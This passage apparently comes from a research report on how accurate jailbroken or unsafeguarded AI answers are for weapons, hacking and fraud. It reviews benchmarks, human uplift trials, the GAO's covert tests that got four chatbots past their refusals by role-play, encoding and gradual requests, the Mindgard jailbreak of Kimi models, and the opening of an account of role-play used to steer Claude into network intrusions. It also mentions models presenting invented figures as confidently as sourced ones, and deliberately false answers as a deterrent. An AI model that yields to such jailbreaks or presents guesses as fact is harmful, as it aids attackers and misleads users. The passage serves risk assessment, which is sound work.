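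Neither test gives a good estimate of how often a current model's jailbroken chemistry answers are wrong. The small test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities* comes closer, but it used harmless tasks and the model is now old.

### Knowledge, planning and judgement

A jailbroken answer about making something dangerous can fail because the model lacks the facts or can't organise them into a plan, and a judge may miss either problem. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge, planning and judging separately, without jailbreaks, to find out whether high attack success rates reflect real ability.

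To test knowledge, the researchers collected manuals and underground web pages about drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud, and turned them into more than 20,000 questions. Some required a written answer, which they scored by the share of expected keywords it contained. Others were true-or-false or multiple-choice with four options. They asked each four-option question three times with the options in a different order, and gave credit only if the model was right every time, which would happen 1.6% of the time with random guessing.

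The planning test replaced harmful tasks with harmless ones that have a similar structure, such as asking how to eliminate pests instead of how to destroy humanity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how complete and logical the plans were. The table gives the results for four models answering normally. Results for the knowledge questions are averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Keywords recalled | Four options, right all three times | True or false | Completeness of harmless plans (0 to 1) |
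|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 55.0% | 64.8% | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.3% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.6% | 58.0% | 61.6% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4% | 46.5% | 63.7% | 0.84 |
| Random guessing | – | 1.6% | 50% | – |

The models could plan but often lacked the facts. They were only moderately better than chance at telling true statements from false ones, so asking a model to check its own dangerous answer would not help much. Yan and colleagues conclude that a successful jailbreak is not good evidence that the model has accurate information on the subject, and that in many such successes the model made up an answer and the judge accepted it.

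That conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, because it never checks jailbroken answers against the facts. The knowledge scores may also be too low. A correct answer can use different words from the expected ones. A model that refused to answer would produce no keywords and score as if it lacked the knowledge, which might explain why GPT-4o did no better than the small Qwen model. And if an underground manual behind the answer key is wrong, a correct answer loses marks.

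Yan and colleagues also argue that the models have considerable hidden knowledge, because the models answered between 82% and 84% of the four-option questions correctly at least once in three tries. This is less impressive than it sounds, since random guessing would get 58% right in three tries.

The planning scores have a different weakness. A plan to get rid of pests may have the same outline as a plan to kill people, but substituting one for the other removes the technical detail that makes a dangerous project hard. High scores here show little more than that poor organisation is unlikely to be what limits a model.

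To test judgement, the researchers wrote 50 harmful answers based on real information, then replaced the facts with false ones in stages while keeping the malicious tone. They had the same four models judge these answers, using five sets of instructions from earlier research. When every real fact had been replaced, GPT-4o still counted between 60% and 100% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, depending on the instructions. With the JailbreakBench instructions, all four models counted at least 98% as successful. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the facts changed the verdicts only slightly.

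An attacker who uses such a judge to search automatically for better jailbreaks will select answers that sound more sinister, whether or not they are more accurate. Yan and colleagues see this as an accidental protection. It would weaken if the attacker had a judge that could check facts, such as one that compares each step with web sources.

Another comparison of fourteen models, again answering normally, gives separate scores for three subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in all three, getting every ordering right on 69.3% of the questions about drugs, 70.0% of those about explosives and firearms, and 66.5% of those about fraud. The worst model, Claude 3 Haiku, got 36.0%, 20.5% and 29.5%. These models are now old, and the newest ones would probably score higher.

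### Computer code

Errors are easiest to measure in code, because a program either works or it doesn't. Evaluators of hacking ability mostly use "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which they hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system with a security weakness. The model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag, so evaluators don't need to judge whether the attack looks convincing.

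Reflection AI gave Beam 50 challenges from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Beam worked on its own and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Answering normally, it solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert-level one. Irregular keeps its challenges private, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions. Beam was trained to refuse requests for cyberattacks, so a few of its failures may have been refusals rather than mistakes.

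Stronger models make far fewer errors on this kind of task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports on tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI uses in the released model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges that test a single skill, 7 of 11 long scenarios, and 19 of 197 challenges from a harder set called FrontierCyber. Because its success rate ranged from about 10% to 100% depending on difficulty, an error rate for code is meaningful only with a description of the task.

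These figures count a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. This is fair for code, because the person running it can usually tell which attempt worked. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each try, ten independent tries will produce at least one success 97% of the time. Repeated tries are less useful against a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Counting this way would be generous for virology questions, because the user would not know which of several answers to trust.

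The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at the expert level and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The slightly older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.4% and 48.6%. It isn't clear whether the models' safeguards were on, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what the models can do.

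Evaluators can also check whether success on an artificial challenge carries over to real software. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found serious and previously unknown weaknesses in several real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a later model that found an unknown flaw in several versions of a widely used open-source database, including the latest, and wrote a working attack for it. Such results are much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion that an answer looks right, which is usually the best evidence available for biology or chemistry.

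The effect of a jailbreak on this ability is less certain. AgentHarm found little loss in 2024, but it used a single jailbreak and models much weaker than today's. Zhu and colleagues found a 40% loss on long tasks, but those tasks were in biology. The loss might be smaller for hacking, because a jailbroken model that writes faulty code can read the error message and try again. The capture-the-flag results above can't show whether it is, because none of them compares the same model with and without a jailbreak.

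### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud relies on fabrication, which would ruin a laboratory procedure. A phishing email, for example, warns of a problem that doesn't exist, often with an account the recipient doesn't have. Invented reviews and romance scams are also false by design. Such text works if the target believes it, and language models are good at writing believable text.

A fraudster also loses very little when an attempt fails. If someone sends 10,000 messages and 1% of the recipients fall for them, the scheme has 100 victims despite failing 99% of the time. A chemist whose procedure fails that often wastes a great deal of money and may be seriously injured.

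Fraudsters can also judge the output without special knowledge. Most people can tell whether an email reads like a message from a bank, and can ask for another version if it doesn't. Deliberately false compliance is therefore a weak protection against fraud, because the person who asked for the scam would probably notice that it was unconvincing before sending it.

Accuracy matters for some parts of a fraud. A message aimed at one person has to get that person's name, employer or bank right, and moving stolen money requires correct information about how banks and companies operate. The fraud questions from Yan and colleagues cover some of this, including identity fabrication and shell companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering normally in 2025, scored 66.5%, so it still made many mistakes. But those mistakes affect what happens after the victim has paid and the harm to them is done.

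To judge how dangerous a model is for fraud, researchers need to compare the share of people who click, reply or pay when the model writes the message with the share who do so when a person writes it. They can't get these figures from an answer key and have to send messages to people.

### The fields compared

The best recent figures can't be ranked against each other, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how much they reward guessing. The chemistry test offers four options, while the virology test requires an exact selection from up to ten statements, so scores of 78.2% in chemistry and about 54% in virology don't show that models know more chemistry than virology.

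The fields do differ clearly in how much protection an error provides against misuse. Errors protect most in biology, chemistry and explosives, where the user can't check an answer without carrying out the procedure. They protect less in code, where checking is quick, and hardly at all in fraud. Evidence on jailbroken models is scarcest in the fields where errors matter most, and none of the figures in the table comes from such a model.

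| Field | How researchers check answers | Best recent figure | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Answer keys and expert rubrics; programs for some design work | About 54% on the full VCT (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 56.4% on a text-only version (GLM-5.2), against 21.1% for experts on text-only questions | GPT-5.6 Sol: filters off, trained refusals on. GLM-5.2: answering normally |
| Chemistry | Answer keys | 78.2% on WMDP chemistry (GLM-5.3) | Not jailbroken, but the format allowed no refusals |
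| Computer code | Running it | From 19 of 197 to 22 of 22 challenges solved at least once, depending on difficulty (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released model |
| Explosives and firearms | Answer keys based on manuals | 70.0% right in all three orderings (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Answering normally |
| Drugs | Answer keys based on underground web pages | 69.3% right in all three orderings (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Answering normally |
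| Fraud | Answer keys for background knowledge; people's responses for the harm itself | 66.5% on background knowledge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Answering normally |
| Nuclear and radiological subjects | Not covered by the tests above | No figure from these tests | – |

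## Trials in which people use the answers

If a model gets one answer in five wrong, the share of users who fail may be higher or lower than that, because some users notice and fix the model's mistake, while others get a correct answer and then make a mistake of their own. Many users lack tacit skill, which is hands-on ability that people can't fully put into words, such as knowing by touch when dough has been kneaded enough.

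Suppose a model gives 100 beginners a bread recipe each, and 80 of the recipes are right. The beginners notice and correct half of the faulty ones, so 90 of them have a usable recipe, but only 40% of those 90 bake a decent loaf. That makes 36 decent loaves, a failure rate of 64% when only 20% of the original recipes were wrong. Experienced bakers who correct 90% of the faulty recipes, and bake a decent loaf from 95% of the usable ones, would fail only about 7% of the time. If the model improves and gets 90 recipes right, the beginners still produce only 38 decent loaves.

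To measure uplift, the improvement that a model brings over other sources alone, researchers divide volunteers into two groups at random, give both groups the same task and access to the internet, and give one group a model as well. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other. The result can be a ratio or a difference:

uplift as a ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

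uplift as a difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 55% adds five successes per 100 people, but the ratio of the new rate to the old is 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and OpenAI each published a study of whether models help people plan a biological attack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that these and most other public studies dealt with planning and finding information in text. The few that had people do laboratory work were very small or short.

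### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over 39 sessions of four hours each, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected and used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

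All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. Then 76 people got the internet alone, and 77 got the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers set the goal, but participants had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without help from other people. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

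Participants didn't need a jailbreak because the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Those filters therefore can't explain the participants' failures. The models may have kept their trained refusals, but they would seldom refuse the ordinary laboratory work in the trial. The trial therefore comes close to measuring the uplift from unsafeguarded models of that time. Participants who depended on a jailbreak that made the answers worse would presumably have gained less.

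The preregistered main measure was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models and five without them did so. Most of the single-task percentages in the table are derived from the ratios and differences in the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (preliminary task) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
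| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a gap in the models' favour that would be at least that large about 6% of the time if models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one difference looks significant by luck.

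People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average than those without them. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of molecular cloning.

### What so few successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks. One more success in the group with models would have made the two groups nearly equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence that models had no effect, but it does rule out a very large one.

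The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 points. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%, a gain of 15 points. Both gains are above the top of the interval, so the results rule them out.

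The trial could easily have missed a smaller gain. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that the models help at all is 85.5%.

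A modest benefit is thus the best guess, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result because the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance and had to generalise to a "typical" task from only five examples. The estimate of 1.42 also applies to one task, not a whole project.

### Tacit skill and wrong answers

A likely explanation for the small benefit is that the work depends on tacit skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Between the second and the last week, people with models came to rate the models as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

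But tacit skill explains less than the researchers had expected. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves cell culture. The researchers had thought this would be hard, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Far fewer people in either group succeeded at molecular cloning, which depended more on exact information.

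Errors in the answers seem to have mattered most in the cloning task, where the models often got specific details wrong. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no better at asking for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next. This is plausible, but the trial had no expert group for comparison.

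Some of the shortfall may also come from how people used the models. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, so they missed the chance to have the models comment on a photo of their cells. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Extra use may still have helped, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

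### Novices at a computer

Models helped novices much more in a trial done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes this work by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI developers. The trial used eight sets of biology tasks. Its models, which included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from about the same period as the laboratory trial.

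Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks under one of these two conditions. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

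Overall, models raised the novices' accuracy by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and multiplying them by 4.16 turns an accuracy of 5% into about 18%.

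On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. These comparisons favor the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

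The models made no significant difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. With only 15 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it suggests that much of a model's value to novices may come from finding the right source, and that models help less when novices already have it.

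Differences in the tasks and the participants may help explain the contrast with the laboratory results. A participant in the computer trial could paste a question into a model, copy the answer and finish the task, whereas in the laboratory a correct answer only told people what to attempt next. Most of those who answered the written questions were hourly paid staff, and some participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts for them. They may have got more out of a model than an ordinary novice would.

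### Did people catch the errors?

Many participants would have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The model score here may be that of the best model tested, and users couldn't be sure which model was best. Still, human involvement clearly didn't reduce errors overall on these tests.

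On the pathogen test, novices using models did about as well as the average model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects, they scored 27.8%, while the best model scored 21.1%. People may add something useful on less structured questions, but the higher score could also be an artefact, because a few participants found questions from the test posted in full online. The researchers stopped this part of the study early, and it included only 18 questions.

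Most participants tried to check what the models told them. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the participants' notes. It found attempts at checking in 83.1% of cases, and in 51.9% it found doubt about which of several models to believe. But a novice who checks an answer may still not be able to tell whether it is right, and may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When people with models reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. Models therefore made participants slightly better at judging their own answers, but people who are wrongly certain of a procedure have little reason to look for the mistake before starting.

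Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but false answers may deter misuse better than refusals. The overconfidence they found makes this more believable. But they didn't test it by giving some participants deliberately false answers, and their participants weren't risking money or their own safety on the answer.

### How often safeguards got in the way

In the computer study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that current safeguards hardly hinder the misuse of biology, but the evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

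The percentage comes from a model that labelled participants' notes for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and found them in the remaining 10.4% of cases. The instructions for the notes asked about unhelpful or frustrating answers but not specifically about refusals, so some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. The percentages fit a total of 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the study, so some people were probably counted once for each test.

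The study shows that novices can get a great deal of relevant biology from a model with its safeguards on, but not that they could get an openly dangerous answer as easily. SecureBio leaves overtly hazardous material out of its virology test, so its questions are unlikely to trigger refusals. The long virology task was more sensitive, and when the researchers gave it to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the requests.

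### Grading written plans

Some developers run their own trials on dangerous subjects. People write a plan, with or without a model, and experts grade it, but nobody carries it out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and as one reason the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

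Scoring a plan step by step has the same weakness as judging a bread recipe by adding up marks for its parts, because one ruinous mistake may lower the total by only a few marks. Counting critical errors avoids this problem.

*Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent, which lets the model work through several steps on its own.

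The newer model was associated with about a third fewer critical errors, but people using it still averaged more than four. If each of those errors alone would make the plan fail, the user would have to find and fix all of them, and a score of 0.68 greatly overstates how close the plan was to working.

The average also doesn't show how many plans had no critical errors, which matters more for risk. If critical errors fell at random across plans, about 0.14% of plans would have none at an average of 6.6, and about 1.4% would have none at an average of 4.3. Cutting the average by a third would therefore produce ten times as many plans without a critical error. In practice, errors probably cluster in the weaker plans, so plans without one may be more common than either percentage suggests. Developers would give a much better idea of the risk by publishing the full distribution of error counts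 instead of only the average.

Anthropic used different trials for a later model, which underlies both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the version with safeguards for general use. In their system card, Anthropic describes a biology trial with five teams, each with a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Most participants used an early version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, and outside experts graded both trials.

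The chemists with the model did moderately better overall than those without it, and participants judged that it had replaced some of the expertise they lacked. The plans made with the model looked plausible on paper, but the chemists still faced practical problems that it couldn't solve. The comparison group had only three people, so the trial can't give a precise estimate of the benefit.

The card also lists errors users had to deal with. The model made arithmetic mistakes, lost track of requirements in long sessions and produced over-optimistic plans that it later had to revise or withdraw. It gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or invented them, so users could tell the difference only by working them out independently. A trained chemist can do that, but a novice may not know it is necessary. This fits Anthropic's observation that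 people with more expertise got more out of the model.

A separate exercise on a harmless subject produced stronger signs of uplift. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, spent 16 hours designing a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

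Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and if all of them had been equally good, the two best would both have been general biologists one time in five by chance. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is also the graders' estimate.

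These results can't simply be added to the critical-error counts from the Mythos Preview trial, because the tasks and the make-up of the teams were different. Claude Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, doesn't extend that series either; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The evidence that newer models lead to fewer critical errors in plans therefore rests mainly on one comparison between two models.

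### Volunteers, attackers and newer models

Some differences between volunteers and attackers make the trials understate what an attacker could do, and others make them overstate it. The laboratory trial paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and the computer trial paid $28 or $50 an hour. A determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings or ask an expert for advice, none of which the laboratory trial allowed. But its volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials. An attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention and combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

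The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The best models available to the novices in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared. Newer models score higher on written biology tests, and the Mythos Preview results suggest that they also help people write better plans. Neither finding shows how many more novices would succeed at laboratory work, and the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that higher test scores translate directly into practical success.

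Anthropic's trials use newer models, but the company chooses the tasks, the grading criteria and the level of uplift that would count as dangerous. Outside graders reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it. In some of the other biology exercises with Mythos 5, the people who had guided the model also graded the feasibility of the resulting scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, partly because the model recovers poorly from critical errors, but the company says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. Researchers who want to repeat the trials need Anthropic's permission to use the version without safeguards.

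Hong's team published its analysis code and kept the assessors from knowing which participants had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. SecureBio helped run the computer trial and had created several of its tests, but the people who collected the data didn't have the answers to the private tests.

None of these trials compared people using jailbroken answers with people using the same model without safeguards. That comparison would measure how much the jailbreak tax matters to a user. If most novices fail because they can't do the laboratory work, a jailbreak that makes the answers somewhat less accurate may hardly change how many succeed. The lost accuracy could matter more for skilled users, who are more likely to succeed with a correct answer, unless they notice and fix the errors.

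## Evidence from real misuse and outside investigations

When somebody misuses a model outside a trial, usually nobody counts how often such attempts succeed, because the person has no reason to report the result and nobody has an answer key. Most evidence about the accuracy of these answers comes from people who read them afterwards or who set out to get similar answers themselves. How useful each case is as evidence therefore depends on who checked the answers and what they could check.

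### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on dangerous conversations between real users and ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026), hundreds of people had asked about poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and some had received step-by-step instructions. *WSJ*, a longer summary from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, adds that most of the requests were about making poisons.

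OpenAI employees who assessed the answers described some of the instructions as simple enough for a high-school student with an interest in biology. That is a judgement about clarity, and incorrect instructions can be just as easy to follow. Experts in biology and counterterrorism later read the conversations and concluded that some answers were lethally accurate.

People familiar with the matter told the newspaper what the experts had concluded. The experts found some answers accurate, but the summaries omit how many conversations they read and what share of the answers was accurate, so an error rate can't be calculated. The experts also judged the answers by reading them, which has the weaknesses of any expert review. Still, the finding shows that dangerous answers reached real users and that the experts found no fatal mistake in at least a few of them.

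Many of these answers probably did not come from jailbreaks. Antena 3 describes the models as working largely without restrictions when they gave the instructions. The Norwegian article *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (Digi.no, 2026) mentions users who got round the restrictions, but its example is a well-known role-play about napalm. If a model answered a plain request, no jailbreak could have made its answer worse. The experts' verdict is therefore better evidence about what information ChatGPT had than about the accuracy of jailbroken answers.

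An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could hurt people, evaluates every model before release, and can detect and interrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, also quotes the spokesperson calling the safety measures "significantly stronger" than before. In the reply, the spokesperson didn't dispute the experts' view of the answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn.

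### Specialists who asked the questions themselves

Specialists have also questioned chatbots and judged their answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation from April 2026, in which biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies described detailed answers from several widely available chatbots. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that one of these experts, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared chatbot conversations with the Times.

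Experts are good judges of a chatbot's answers, but they may also get better answers than a beginner would, because they ask precise questions, notice weak replies and ask again. However, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Times that one chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. A model that does this reliably could partly make up for a beginner not knowing what to ask.

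Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. The claim about public information concerns marginal risk, and it could be true even if the answers were entirely accurate. Whether the outputs could enable harm is harder to judge from a transcript. The experts themselves said an attack would still require considerable expertise.

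Specialists have also found faults in such answers. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, mentions a reply that ran to several thousand words and resembled a step-by-step laboratory protocol. Experts noted technical inaccuracies in it. NBC News ran tests in 2025 and had Stef Batalis, a biotechnology expert at Georgetown University, review ten answers from one of OpenAI's open-weight models. According to a news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), a blog, she found that the individual steps were correct, but the model had combined them from different sources and they would not work as complete instructions.

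That is only one reviewer's opinion of ten answers, reported at third hand, but it illustrates what step-by-step scoring can miss. It also suggests why experts disagree about similar material. An expert who checks the facts may call an answer accurate, while another who imagines carrying out the whole procedure may call it useless.

### The Government Accountability Office's tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, went further and tried to check whole plans. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the models as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. The GAO published its findings on 18 November 2026 as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

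The investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. All four platforms refused at first. The investigators then used several types of jailbreak, including role-play, encoding and a gradual series of harmless-looking requests, and got what they wanted from each platform in under 12 hours.

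Specialists judged the plans at least partly workable. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that his team showed the bomb instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. Walsh adds in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that experts expected the grid attack to have an effect. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the investigators checked other details through research and visits to the sites.

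The GAO called the plans "largely viable", though its investigators found several mistakes, some of them only by visiting the site. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were free of hallucinations and that only the grid plans had problems. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists an error that, going by the other accounts of the plans, must belong to one of the bomb plans, so he may have meant only the instructions for the device. The GAO considered none of the reported mistakes critical, and a real attacker could also have found some of them by visiting the site.

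The GAO changed some of its checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. A specialist's opinion that a device would work is stronger evidence than a general model's assessment, but it doesn't show that an untrained person could build the device without making a mistake or getting caught.

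MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says the investigators assembled the plans that the specialists judged from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. If a platform gave a wrong detail and an investigator replaced it with a correct one, the final plan would look more accurate than the platform's answers. OpenAI complained that the GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the other material. The GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's statements were correct.

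Only a minority of the answers were useful. Walsh recalled that one company had examined more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and classed about a third of the replies as harmless, a third as refusals and most of the rest as attempts to redirect the user to something safer. OpenAI said that three responses fell short of its policies, and that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the same prompts. IBTimes UK reports that the company reviewed 325 responses, so by OpenAI's count fewer than 1% were violations. OpenAI did this analysis itself, and a reply that looks harmless can still supply part of a plan. If only a few answers out of hundreds matter, the average error rate across all of them is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, which depends on whether those few are right and whether the attacker recognises them.

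Anthropic objected that the GAO could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group working without a model. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered measuring any speed advantage outside its scope. It also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the platforms. Even if the four tests were a random sample of skilled attempts, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%.

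Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so it could reproduce them. The GAO has withheld its prompts and the most sensitive parts of the plans, which is sensible but means outsiders have to trust its specialists.

### Jailbroken Kimi models

In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations, made recommendations and offered further ideas. Moonshot said it was conducting an internal review and talking with Mindgard.

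Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, so its findings are evidence about Kimi's safeguards but not about the accuracy of the answers, which could have been correct, invented or deliberately false.

Mindgard also warned that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on computers connected to the model, where mistakes are easier to spot. Kimi is open-weight, so people can also run it on their own machines, where Moonshot has no logs it could use to check how accurate the answers were.

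### False results in an espionage campaign

The clearest public account of a model's errors hindering an attacker is Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used role-play to persuade Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. They then had it search for weaknesses in the networks of about 30 organisations, break in and collect data, while people approved the main decisions.

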